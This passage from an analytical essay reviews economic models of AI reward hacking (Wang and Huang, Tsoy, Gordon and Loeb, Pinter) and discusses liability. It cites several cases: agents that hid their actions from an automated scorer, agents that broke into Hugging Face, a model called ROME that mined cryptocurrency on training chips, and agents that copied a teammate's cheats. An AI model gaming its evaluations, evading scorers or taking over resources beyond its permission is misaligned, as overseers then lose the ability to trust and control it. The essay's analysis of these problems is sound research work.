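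A firm also has little reason to make that sacrifice for the sake of others. If 10,000 firms each run one copy of the same model as an agent, each firm faces a 1% chance of a hack whether or not the other 9,999 would suffer one on the same day. Unless a firm expects a general failure to make its own losses worse, its break-even rate is the same in both cases, and it will sensibly buy whichever model is best. If most firms judge the same model to be best, most will end up using it.

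## Two models of how far companies will reduce failures

Two papers use economic models to explain why some reward hacking persists. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that divides its effort among several aspects of a job when evaluators check only some of them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much the companies that sell and use AI will each pay to make it safer. Both papers are purely theoretical, so they can't be used to estimate how often reward hacking occurs.

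### Why agents neglect what nobody checks

Wang and Huang build on a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom of workers who have several tasks. If an employer can measure only some of the tasks and pays a bonus for those, workers put less effort into the rest. For example, warehouse packers who are paid by the parcel pack more parcels but take less care, so more items break. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may sometimes do better to pay a flat wage.

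Wang and Huang put an AI agent in the worker's place and make five assumptions:

- The quality of a piece of work has more than one aspect.
- Evaluators check fewer aspects than there are.
- The agent puts more effort into whatever the evaluation rewards.
- The agent's effort is limited.
- As an agent gains tools, the number of aspects grows faster than the number of tools, because tools can also go wrong in combination.

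They also assume that the agent acts as if it weighs the evaluation against what its designer really wants, with a weight λ between zero and one on the evaluation. From this and the first four assumptions, they prove that the agent puts less effort into the unchecked aspects than the designer would like, and that the work is worth less than it could have been with the same effort.

To predict which aspects will suffer, they calculate an index for each:

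D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ).

Here w is how much the designer cares about the aspect and r is how strongly the evaluation rewards it. For an unchecked aspect, r is zero, so D is 1 − λ, its lowest possible value.

Suppose a designer cares equally about whether the agent's code passes its tests, whether people can read it, and whether the agent leaves other people's files alone. This example uses invented numbers, with w equal to 1 for each goal and λ equal to 0.5, and assumes that quality rises with the square root of effort.

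| Aspect | Reward in the evaluation | Index | Agent's share of effort | Designer's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests | 3 | 2.0 | 73% | 33% |
| Readable code | 1.2 | 1.1 | 22% | 33% |
| Leaving other files alone | 0 | 0.5 | 5% | 33% |

The work is worth 11% less to the designer than it could have been. Wang and Huang mistakenly treat an index above one as a sign that the agent puts too much effort into an aspect of the work. In this example, readability has an index of 1.1 but gets too little effort. Because total effort is limited, a heavily rewarded aspect can draw effort away from even one that the evaluation slightly overvalues. The index works better as a ranking, in which the aspects with the lowest scores are the ones the agent will neglect most.

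A developer can calculate this ranking before releasing a model, which an employer can seldom do for a bonus scheme. It can compute how a reward model's score responds to each aspect and ask experts how much each one matters. For instance, if raters can't tell when an unwelcome answer is right and a pleasing one is wrong, the reward for pleasing will be too high, and the index will predict flattery. But somebody has to list the aspects first, and a developer wouldn't have listed agents running a secret message board if it had never imagined that they might. All unchecked aspects also have the same index, so untidy comments and a break-in would rank equally.

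Wang and Huang prove that some neglect remains whenever λ is above zero and something goes unchecked, but their theorem sets no minimum for the amount, so their description of reward hacking as "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug" overstates the result. If training reduced λ to 0.05 in the example, the loss would fall from 11% to 0.2%.

### More tools, less checking

The fifth assumption leads to a claim about agents. If every pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check, an agent with T tools has T + T(T − 1)/2 aspects to its work. Adding a tool takes little work, but checking it against all the others takes more each time. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of aspects that evaluators check falls towards zero as tools are added. The table assumes that a developer can pay for five checks per tool. Its last column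 uses the square-root rule and λ = 0.5 from the example above, with equal importance for every aspect and a reward of 3 for every checked aspect.

| Tools | Aspects | Aspects checked | Share checked | Value lost through misdirected effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 91% | 3% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 10% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 5,000 | 1% | 4% |

The fall in coverage follows from the assumptions. Wang and Huang also say that hacking gets worse without limit, but the last column shows that this doesn't follow. Their proof cites an earlier result for the step from lower coverage to greater distortion, but that result doesn't contain the step. In their model the harm comes from the contrast between checked and unchecked aspects. When almost nothing is checked, the agent has little reason to favor some aspects at the expense of the rest, so the loss shrinks again, much as the flat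 wage can beat the bonus. This depends on the generous assumption that the agent pursues all the unchecked aspects in the proportions its designer would choose. An agent that had learned nothing about those aspects might well become more harmful with every tool, as Wang and Huang expect. They suggest testing this by giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the quality of what the evaluation ignores.

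Even the fall in coverage is disputable, because it requires each tool to interact with a fixed fraction of all the others. If each new tool interacts with only about ten others, however many there are, the number of aspects grows roughly in proportion to the number of tools, and the number of checks can grow at the same rate.

Another objection is that one reviewer could judge the finished job as a whole. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the reviewer. Their reply is not convincing, because one score can depend on many aspects of the work. If the reviewer lowered the score by the right amount whenever any aspect suffered, the agent would gain nothing by neglecting any of them, but in practice no reviewer notices everything.

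Wang and Huang present the most alarming part of their paper as conjecture. They suggest that a weak agent works within its evaluation, while an agent above some threshold of ability finds it worthwhile to put effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Just above the threshold, a more capable agent might then serve its designer worse than a less capable one. They assume that evaluation becomes less accurate as agents improve, and they leave one step of the argument unproved. The agents that disguised their actions from an automated scorer in the July breach did something similar, though one case isn't enough to show that a threshold exists.

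Nobody in the model buys AI, pays for a failure or decides how much checking to fund. The equilibrium in the paper's title therefore explains why some hacking remains, but not what rate a market would accept.

### One developer and several competing deployers

Tsoy supplies the buyers and the prices. In this model one developer rents a language model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot cuts an agency's costs, but now and then it gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency pays for that in penalties or lost reputation. In the main version of the model such accidents cost the developer nothing directly. The companies move in this order:

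1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The deployers compete, each choosing how much to sell.

Everyone anticipates the later steps, so the developer has a reason to invest in safety even though it doesn't pay for accidents. A safer model saves the deployers money, and they will pay a higher fee for it.

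A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/n^β.

Here n is the effective amount of safety data behind the model, combining the developer's data with the deployer's. The developer's data counts for less because it is less relevant to any one deployer's work. The constant a is the cost with perfect training, including any accidents that no amount of data prevents. The constant b is the extra cost of accidents when n is 1, and β measures how quickly data reduces that extra cost. When β is 1, the accident term has the same shape as the curve used earlier to find a developer's chosen rate.

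Suppose each booking would cost an agency $500 with perfect training, and accidents add $10/√n to that (so β is 0.5). Every dollar added to the cost per booking reduces the agency's profit by $100,000. The agency buys all its safety data itself, in batches at $500 each.

| Batches of data | Cost per booking | Profit lost to accidents | Cost of data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $510.00 | $1,000,000 | $500 | $1,000,500 |
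| 4 | $505.00 | $500,000 | $2,000 | $502,000 |
| 25 | $502.00 | $200,000 | $12,500 | $212,500 |
| 100 | $501.00 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 400 | $500.50 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |

Going from one batch to four saves half a million dollars for $1,500. Going from 100 to 400 also halves the accidents, but it costs $150,000 and saves $50,000. If A is the profit lost per dollar of extra unit cost and p is the price of a batch, the cheapest amount is

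n = (βbA/p)^(1/(1 + β)),

which here is 1,000^(2/3), or 100 batches. The agency stops there with $100,000 of accident losses still on its books, because one more batch would save slightly less than it costs.

### Who invests too much and who too little

A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which helps it win customers from its rivals. The agency gains from those sales, but the industry as a whole does not, because they only move from one company to another. Competing deployers therefore tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. People outside the industry have no reason to want less investment on that account, since the comparison considers only the industry's profit.

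Suppose five agencies sell holidays that are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from unrelated to identical products). Tsoy's formulas give different targets depending on whose interests are counted.

| What the target maximises | Batches per agency | Agency's accident cost per booking |
|---|---|---|
| The industry's joint profit | 57 | $1.33 |
| Each agency's own profit | 100 | $1.00 |
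| Industry profit plus customers' benefit from the product | 105 | $0.98 |
| The same, less accident harm to customers equal to the agency's own | 155 | $0.80 |

In the third row, customers matter only as buyers who like low prices. If the products were more alike, the agencies would overshoot that target too. The fourth row uses an extension in which accidents also hurt customers in ways that nobody compensates, and the competing agencies then fall well short. Harm to strangers would have the same effect if it grew with sales. But Tsoy points out that safer AI makes the product cheaper, so people buy more of it and suffer more of the accidents that training can't prevent. If most accidents were of that kind, the best level of investment could even be lower.

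More competitors also do not necessarily mean safer products. In Tsoy's model, the deployers' own target falls as their number grows, because each additional rival leaves every agency with fewer sales and so with less to gain from lowering the cost of a booking.

The developer is more likely to invest too little. Its training improves the model for all five agencies, but the developer recovers only part of the benefit through fees. If it has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription, and needs four times the data to make the model twice as useful to an agency, it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Charging by the amount of text processed makes the shortfall slightly worse. The five agencies would be willing to pay jointly for more data, but each negotiates alone and pays only for its own benefit.

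This does not necessarily make the final product less safe. If the developer's work is equivalent to 40 batches for each agency, each buys another 60, and if it is equivalent to 20, each buys 80. The total is 100 either way. But the industry spends more money, because five companies pay separately for training that one could have done for all of them. Safety improves only when the developer supplies more than the deployers would have reached by themselves, and the deployers then add nothing.

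This part of the model fits reward hacking poorly. A firm that rents a closed model can restrict its access and check its work, but it often can't retrain the model to stop cheating. If the developer underinvests in preventing hacks and deployers can't make up the shortfall, more hacks occur.

The prospect of higher fees also doesn't encourage companies to improve the safety of models they never sell, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

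### Standards, audits, fines and subsidies

A minimum standard for the deployers' finished products has no effect if the products already exceed it. A requirement equivalent to 80 batches would not affect agencies that choose 100. A requirement of 155 would reduce accidents by about a fifth. In the example with harm to customers, it would lower industry profit by about $19,000 per agency and benefit customers by about $29,500. Tsoy finds that such a standard never causes the developer to invest less, but deployers may give up using AI if the standard is too strict.

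Regulators can instead audit the developer and require it to do a minimum amount of safety training. The deployers then cut back their own spending, but the total never falls. As long as the deployers still do some training themselves, a moderate requirement also raises the industry's profit, because the developer's single investment replaces several. An excessive requirement could drive the developer out of the market.

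Fines work by raising b, the cost of accidents. In the example, doubling b makes an agency buy 59% more data and reduces accidents by 21%, but lowers its profits. A subsidy that halves the price of data has the same effect on safety and leaves the agency better off, but costs the public about $40,000 per agency. While the agencies are still buying data, paying the developer to train more mostly replaces their spending, so only a subsidy to the agencies makes the product safer. Once the developer trains more than the agencies would choose, the subsidy has to go to the developer. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of that money by taxing the companies that benefit.

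Moving existing liability from deployers to the developer changes only the fee, because the developer passes the cost on. Making the developer pay for harm that previously cost the companies nothing usually increases investment, unless training can barely reduce that harm. In that case, the new liability mainly makes the business less profitable, so there is less reason to invest in it.

Tsoy cites a model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari that is less favorable to regulation. They studied one developer and one deployer and found that weak safety rules could backfire and reduce investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs and the absence of competition and bargaining. Because the results depend on such modeling choices, neither is a safe guide to a particular law.

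Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which is a large assumption because auditors, like other evaluators, check only some aspects of the work. Wang and Huang's argument therefore applies to audits too. A developer that trains its models to pass the audit may get models that neglect whatever the auditor doesn't check. A nominal standard of 155 batches could then deliver much less.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk. It covers lesser errors that become steadily rarer with more data, and it assumes that accidents rise in proportion to use, which leaves out correlated failures. It also applies only if AI changes costs slightly and drives no company out of business. The model is most useful for everyday hacks that annoy customers, and it gives no reason to leave severe incidents to the market.

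### When it pays to stop spending

Tsoy's accident cost has the same mathematical form as a cost in an older model of computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of data. Without further protection, a breach has probability v and would cost L, so the expected loss is vL. Each additional dollar of protection lowers the probability by less than the one before. The company should stop spending when another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar.

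*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives the example of a company with data worth $100 million and a 20% chance of a breach, so its expected loss is $20 million. Spending z million dollars on security divides that chance by 1 + z. The first million saves $10 million, the second $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth $1 million. Any further spending would save less than it costs, so the company spends at most $4 million, which leaves a 4% chance of losing the $100 million.

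Sometimes a company does best to spend nothing more on protection. In one example from Gordon and Loeb, a company faces a 25% chance of losing $400,000, an expected loss of $100,000, but should spend nothing more because the first dollar would save no more than a dollar. They also describe a kind of risk for which protection is worth buying only when the chance of a breach is in the middle range. If a breach is nearly certain, as when a secret can leak by a dozen routes, closing one of them hardly helps. A deployer might likewise take a task away from an agent that almost always finds some way to cheat on it.

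Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both of the risk curves they studied, a company should never spend more than 1/e (about 37%) of its expected loss. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved the same limit for a much wider class of curves, those where no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

To prove this, let z be the amount the company spends and R the expected loss that remains when it stops. The last dollar spent reduced the expected loss by one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of what remained. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction of the loss remaining at the time, so the original expected loss must have been at least R·e^(z/R). Spending as a share of the original loss is therefore at most (z/R)·e^(−z/R), which never exceeds 1/e.

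Tsoy's cost curve meets Lelarge's condition, and for any particular β the ceiling on spending is even lower. The ceiling is 25% of expected losses when β is 1 and about 19% when β is 0.5. The travel agency, which started with $1 million of expected losses, spends only 5% of that.

The 37% ceiling applies to the expected losses of whoever decides how much to spend. Suppose a breach at the company with the $100 million data set would also cost outsiders $400 million. The total expected loss is then $100 million, and the best spending for society is $9 million, which lowers the chance of a breach to 2%. That spending is 9% of the total expected loss but 45% of the company's own expected loss of $20 million, so a company that capped its spending at 37% of its own expected loss would spend too little. Gordon and Loeb's original model left out such external costs, as well as catastrophic losses,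 attackers who adapt to new defences, and separate sets of data that are at risk together, all of which matter for AI agents.

The bound can also fail when all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions hold. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs risk curves that satisfy those conditions and still justify spending almost 50% of the expected loss. After relaxing one condition on how smoothly the curve bends, Willemson got arbitrarily close to 100%. These curves violate Lelarge's condition because they fall to zero, or nearly zero, at a finite cost. For example, if $990,000 would remove a danger with an expected loss of $1 million, and each dollar reduced the danger about as much as the last, it would be worth spending almost the whole $990,000. Willemson also mentions earlier counterexamples by Kjell Hausken, including curves on which early spending achieves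 little and later spending achieves a lot.

Nobody knows which kind of curve describes reward hacking. Patching loopholes one by one probably gives diminishing returns, so a developer can sensibly stop early. Work on a general method for making models try honestly at every task might follow a curve more like Hausken's, with the hack rate falling only after years of expensive research. A developer that judged such a project by the results of its first few million dollars would abandon it, even if finishing it would have been worth far more than it cost.

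## Pinter's model of an economy with misaligned agents

Tsoy's model leaves out failures that hit many companies at once. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) includes such a failure in a model of a whole economy. Gabor Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, but the paper, dated November 25, gives Pinter's own views. In the model, wages and prices adjust until supply matches demand, so cheating by some firms' AI agents can change how much other firms' agents cheat.

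### How an agent divides its capacity

Every firm in the model gives its computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent uses part of it for useful work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task that earns a proxy score. In Pinter's running example, a software firm's agent uses some of its computing capacity to pass performance evaluations without delivering the software.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a real diversion of capacity, though for a different purpose. It reports that a model called ROME used graphics chips meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency. ROME's developers first noticed unauthorised behavior through security monitoring, since the training results had shown nothing odd.

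Diversion does not include honest work that fails or ordinary waste. *ComputeWise* (2026) tested eight leading models on machine-learning experiments and found that, without help, they used only 52% of their chip time on work the answer needed. Poor planning may account for most of the rest, so a firm can't find its diversion rate by measuring wasted computing power.

Let A be the firm's capacity and b the amount diverted, which leaves a = A − b for useful work. The agent chooses b to maximise

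mΠ(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

The first term is the firm's profit, Π, multiplied by m, the share the firm can expect to keep given a possible economy-wide loss. The second term is the proxy score. The weight ψ measures how much the score matters to the agent, and b₀ measures how slowly the opportunities to earn it run out. Because of the logarithm, each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before.

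An agent that diverts anything stops at the point where

mΠₐ = ψ/(b₀ + b).

The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit, and the right side is the resulting gain in the score. If the left side is larger when b is zero, the agent diverts nothing, so an agent can have a misaligned objective and never act on it. The owner knows the objective but, in the basic model, can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

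### Two forces that pull against each other

Diversion makes the remaining useful work more valuable. Suppose AI capacity has an output elasticity of 0.2 (1% more useful capacity raises output by about 0.2%) and labour has an elasticity of 0.4. If every agent halves its useful work and wages stay the same, the profit from one more useful unit rises by 59%. But firms with less useful AI also want fewer workers, and because the number of workers is fixed, wages fall by about 13%. Cheaper labour brings the total rise in profit per extra useful unit to 74%. Diverting another unit therefore reduces the firm's profit by more than before, which restrains the agent. Pinter calls this price discipline, and it works even if nobody catches the agent cheating.

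The second force comes from the danger of a common loss, which destroys part of every firm's output. If X is total diversion, the chance of a common loss is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ measures how dangerous each diverted unit is. People keep a fraction ρ of their income if the loss occurs, so m = 1 − q + ρq. As diversion rises, firms can expect to keep less of their profit, and useful work becomes less attractive to the agent. The proxy score keeps its full value, because a test passed today still counts if the firm loses its income tomorrow. If the loss reduced the score by the same proportion, this second force would disappear, although the danger itself would remain.

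Pinter gives two reasons to expect common losses. An agent can damage systems outside its own firm, as in the Hugging Face breach, and a failure at one firm can spread through software that many firms share. As an example of the second, Pinter cites research on a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which did not involve an AI agent. Network disruptions followed immediately at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals in the study.

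Both forces require the agent to care about its firm's profit and to know how wages and risk affect it. Pinter suggests that an agent might value revenue because it pays for the agent's computing power. This doesn't fit well with the agents in the July breach, whose main aim was to find out how a scorer worked. Price discipline is more plausible if it comes from people, who would put more effort into correcting agents when useful work becomes valuable, but they would act late and miss some of the cheating. Imitation could have much the same effect as the second force. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated far more often after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, without calculating future profits.

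Agents might cheat less if they took over more human work. In one variant of the model, Pinter reduces the share of tasks that need people from 65% to 55%. Wages fall by 11% and become a weaker restraint, but useful AI work earns so much more that diversion drops from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%. This comparison holds the amount of AI fixed, but firms would probably buy more, which could cancel the improvement.

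Another variant lets one controller direct the agents of many firms, as a large AI provider might. The controller takes into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which encourages it to divert more, and that diversion endangers all its clients at once, which encourages it to divert less. Concentrating control can therefore raise or lower diversion, depending on which effect is stronger.

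### Three outcomes in the same economy

If the chance of a common loss were fixed, the model would have exactly one equilibrium. When that chance depends on diversion, each agent's best choice depends on how much it expects the others to divert. An equilibrium here is a level of diversion that agents expect and that then occurs, which differs from a break-even rate or the rate a developer chooses.

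Pinter's example sets capacity and productivity at 1 and uses the elasticities above, with b₀ = 0.1, ψ = 0.023, ξ = 5 and ρ = 0.01. With these values, there are three levels of diversion at which the expectations that produce the diversion prove correct. The other figures in the table follow from the model's equations, and output is relative to an economy with no diversion.

| Capacity diverted | Output before any common loss | Chance of a common loss | Output people can expect to keep | Stable? |
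|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 14% | 86% | Yes |
| 35% | 92% | 83% | 16% | No |
| 87% | 66% | 99% | 1.5% | Yes |

Pinter classifies outcomes as stable or unstable using a simple rule, in which agents guess the level of diversion and take the level that results as their next guess. If they expect 30%, they divert about 28%, and repeated guesses fall towards 3%. If they expect 40%, they divert about 42%, and the guesses climb towards 87%. Guesses stay at the middle value only if they start exactly there. Pinter does not claim that a real economy would move between the outcomes in this way.

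The climb ends at 87% because useful work is by then so scarce that one more unit of it adds over five times as much output as it would in an economy without diversion. This is enough to stop agents from diverting the rest, even though a common loss is almost certain.

The parameters are extreme. A common loss destroys 99% of output, and the "good" outcome still carries a 14% chance of it, which nobody would call tolerable. Pinter proves that there can be only one equilibrium whenever

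ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) / (4(1 − γ)) < 1,

where γ is the output elasticity of AI, here 0.2. The left side is 1.70 in the example. If the loss destroyed half of output instead, it would be 0.86, and the two worse outcomes would vanish. Multiple equilibria therefore need shared losses that are both severe and sensitive to diversion.

When those conditions hold, a small change in the agents can have a large effect. Raising the proxy weight ψ by 18%, from 0.023 to 0.0272, increases diversion in the low outcome from 3% to about 15%. Just above 0.0272, the low outcome no longer exists, and the only remaining equilibrium has diversion of about 90%. Lowering ψ back to 0.023 would not necessarily undo the damage, because the high outcome persists until ψ falls below about 0.0167. An economy could therefore have a modest amount of cheating for years and then move to the high outcome after a small increase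 in ψ.

### Why firms can buy too much AI

Pinter next lets firms decide how much capacity to install. Each owner knows that its agent will divert some of that capacity. Owners take wages and the risk of a common loss as given because one small firm barely affects either, although all firms expanding together would affect both.

In the paper's main example, a common loss destroys half of output and agents divert about 34% of capacity. An owner considering one more unit of capacity expects about 69% of it to go into useful work. If every firm adds a unit, competition for workers raises wages and the extra diversion raises the risk, so only about 64% of the added capacity does. Firms settle on a capacity of 1, where the last unit's cost and benefit to them are both 0.200 in the paper's measure of welfare. Society's benefit from that unit is only 0.141. Human welfare would be highest at a capacity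 of 0.86, or 14% less AI.

About three-quarters of the gap between 0.200 and 0.141 comes from the greater chance of a common loss, which is an external cost. Another fifth comes from higher wages, which only move income from owners to workers but make useful work less profitable, so agents divert more. The rest arises because the added risk itself encourages diversion.

The wage part disappears if firms hire their workers before the agents divide up the capacity, but the two parts that come from risk remain. If owners can prevent diversion altogether, all three parts disappear and private investment is exactly right. In the model, therefore, poor control over agents causes the excessive investment, and cutting AI capacity is a second-best remedy.

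### How a second sector can reverse the result

Suppose the economy makes a final product from software and consumer devices. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, so useful work in software earns more, and the software agents divert less. This drop in diversion can exceed any increase in diversion among device makers.

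In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert about 61% of capacity in software and only 0.25% in devices. Adding one unit of device capacity lowers total diversion by 0.021 units and raises welfare, while adding one unit of software capacity raises diversion by 0.634 units and lowers welfare. Firms are therefore buying too little AI for devices and too much for software.

The effect of a charge on AI capacity therefore depends on the type of capacity. Pinter models a charge equal to 10% of the average cost of installing another unit, with the money returned to households. Charging software raises welfare by the equivalent of a 0.078% increase in everyone's consumption. Charging devices lowers it by the equivalent of 0.032%, and charging both raises it by 0.047%. The gains are small, and the policy would require a government to know where agents cheat most.

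The reversal is fairly robust in one respect, since expanding device capacity raised welfare in 25 of 27 combinations of proxy weights. It lowered total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 combinations where welfare rose, the extra output was worth the extra risk.

The welfare gain from more device capacity is fragile in other respects. The device agents in the example run out of ways to earn their proxy score almost at once. When Pinter makes those opportunities run out 300 times more slowly, more device capacity lowers welfare. The gain also requires that buyers can't easily replace software with devices. In the example, if a 1% change in relative prices shifts relative demand by more than 3.5%, the price of software no longer rises enough to restrain its agents. These conditions seem too special to support a general case for expanding AI, but they count against a uniform limit on it.

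### When checking pays

Owners can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make the proxy score less attractive. In the model, each additional unit of checking reduces ψ by the same percentage, and the cost of checking rises with the square of the amount.

More checking reduces diversion, but firms don't necessarily check too little. When one firm checks more, it gains useful work at the going wage. When all firms check more, they compete for the same workers, so wages rise and each gains less than it expected. Without common risk, owners would spend slightly too much on checking from society's point of view. With common risk, checking also protects other firms, and this benefit may or may not outweigh the wage effect.

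Moving money from capacity to checking avoids the problem. In Pinter's example, firms choose a capacity of 1.196 and agents divert 0.443 of it. Suppose every firm cuts its capacity by 0.0054 and spends the savings on enough checking to reduce ψ by 1%. Diversion then falls by slightly more than 0.0054, so firms have in effect given up only capacity that the agents would have diverted. Useful output barely rises, so wages barely rise either, and the lower risk is almost entirely a gain.

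In this example, extra checking alone would also raise welfare, but only about half as much for the same amount of checking. The proof for the shift covers small moves away from the amounts firms would choose for themselves. It doesn't show that a government subsidy for checking would work, because firms might respond by changing their capacity in some other way.

The result supports spending more on control relative to computing power, but it depends on the assumption that checks always make cheating less attractive. Greenblatt worried that checking and correction would leave hidden kinds of cheating in place. If a check only changed where agents cheat, it would cost money without lowering ψ, and the argument for spending relatively more on control would fail.

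### Asking language models for the numbers

Nobody has measured ψ, ξ or ρ, so Pinter asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to estimate them. Each model gave three assessments of an imaginary British economy with 10,000 identical software firms, whose agents worked ten million hours in a year. The main questions were how strongly agents would favor the proxy score over profit, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income people would keep after such a loss. Pinter defined a common loss as an event that destroys at least 5% of annual output. The models mostly answered the first question by estimating how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk.

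Pinter put the central answers into the equations. Each of the twelve assessments gave a single equilibrium, with 1.01% to 6.63% of capacity diverted and a 0.10% to 1.33% chance of a common loss.

| Language model | Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.0–2.0% | 0.1–0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0–2.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 5.0–6.1% | 0.4–1.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1–6.6% | 0.9–1.3% |

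These results look reassuring mostly because of the answers the language models supplied. Their central answers already implied diversion of 1% to 6.5% without common risk, and the equations added at most 0.126 percentage points. The exercise does show that the feedback between diversion and common risk is weak if those answers are roughly right. This conclusion held when Pinter varied two assumptions that the language models had not supplied, b₀ and the output elasticity of AI.

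The language models also supplied 36 scenarios, some much worse. Two, both from GPT, imply common-loss chances of about 68% and 83%, with agents diverting roughly 32% and 62% of capacity. One of these chances exceeds the upper estimate given elsewhere in the same response. Pinter also combined values from within one response's ranges to produce three equilibria, but no language model had proposed that combination. Neither the scenarios nor this combination comes with a probability, so they show only that a bad outcome is consistent with the answers.

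Nobody observed an agent diverting anything, so none of this was measured. The language models' answers also differed in what they counted. Some described agents manipulating tests inside a firm, while others described actions that affected shared systems. Pinter could not verify which model versions produced the answers or what settings were used.

Twelve answers also don't amount to twelve independent opinions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that language models often make the same mistakes, and that the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

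Other researchers have compared language models with human experts on AI risk, with mixed results. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts stayed within 6% of human estimates on average for the probabilities in a ransomware scenario. But their answers varied less than people's and may have understated the total risk. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), the largest gap was on one hacking task, where language models put the chance of success at 51% to 61% and human panels put it at 30% to 39%. Even close agreement would not show that the models' estimates are right, because the human experts may be wrong too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists checking such estimates against real outcomes as an unresolved problem.

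### Diversion and the tolerable rate

Greenblatt's claim is about how often agents cheat and how bad the worst cases are. Pinter's b is a share of computing capacity, which can't be converted into a number of incidents. One agent might spend a week of computing time improving a worthless test score and harm nobody, while another could delete a database in minutes. The roughly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face were a small fraction of the tens of thousands in the test, so the share of capacity diverted to the attack may have been low.

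In the model, every diverted hour is equally dangerous, with ξ and ρ fixed. To represent cheating that becomes rarer but more severe, someone has to change those numbers by hand. If diversion fell by 90% while each diverted hour became ten times as dangerous, the chance of a common loss would not change. Low diversion is therefore no better evidence of safety than a low hack rate.

The model also can't show when firms would refuse to use AI, because its firms can't produce anything without it. As useful capacity approaches zero, the value of another unit grows without limit, so firms keep using their agents even when 87% of capacity is wasted. Pinter acknowledges that letting firms produce without AI would make it possible to study whether they adopt it. Until someone does that, the high-diversion outcome is no evidence that real firms would tolerate so much cheating, and many would go back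 to employing people long before it reached that level.

One variant of the model gives something closer to a break-even rate. If doubling both labour and useful AI doubles a firm's output, the agent diverts a fixed amount whatever the firm's capacity. With Pinter's cost of installation, installing AI is worthwhile for the owner only if the agent would divert no more than half of the capacity. The 50% limit comes from the assumption that this cost rises with the square of capacity. In the model, a firm that installs no AI produces nothing, so the limit is a poor guide to firms that could use people instead.

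Another variant bears on Patel's hope that disasters would bring a halt. In this variant, households save part of their income each year to replace their AI capacity. A common loss that destroys 20% of income leaves them with 20% less AI the next year. Useful AI is then scarcer, agents divert about 7.5% of capacity instead of 10%, and the chance of another loss drops from 4.88% to 2.97%. If no further loss occurs, saving rebuilds the stock and the risk rises again. The economy is temporarily safer only because it is poorer. Nobody in the model learns from the disaster, though real governments and companies might.

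The model has no AI developers either. Firms can't switch to a supplier whose agents cheat less, and no company decides how to train the agents. The common loss reduces all wages and profits by the same fraction, whichever firms' agents caused it, and nobody compensates anyone else.

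## Who pays: liability and insurance

Outside Pinter's model, victims can sometimes sue, and contracts and insurance may then shift the loss to someone else. Together, these help determine how much of the harm a firm bears, and so what hack rate it will accept.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Either rule can make a firm consider harm to strangers that it would otherwise ignore, but only if the victims can identify the firm, have enough at stake to make suing worthwhile, and can collect the money.

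### Firms that cannot pay

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the last of these problems in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to distinguish a loss that would bankrupt it from one ten times larger.

Suppose a firm's agents have a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $200,000 a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year, more than it costs, so society would be better off if the firm took it. The table shows how much the firm itself would save in expected damages, assuming courts would accept the precaution as reasonable care.

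| Firm's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $300 million | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| $1 billion | $500,000 | $1 million |

The largest firm takes the precaution under either rule, and the smallest under neither. The firm with $300 million takes it only under negligence, where doing so removes all its liability. This favors a negligence rule, but courts would have to know which precautions were reasonable, and AI developers disagree about how to stop cheating. A negligence rule also gives a careful firm no reason to use fewer agents, since the firm pays nothing however much harm they do.

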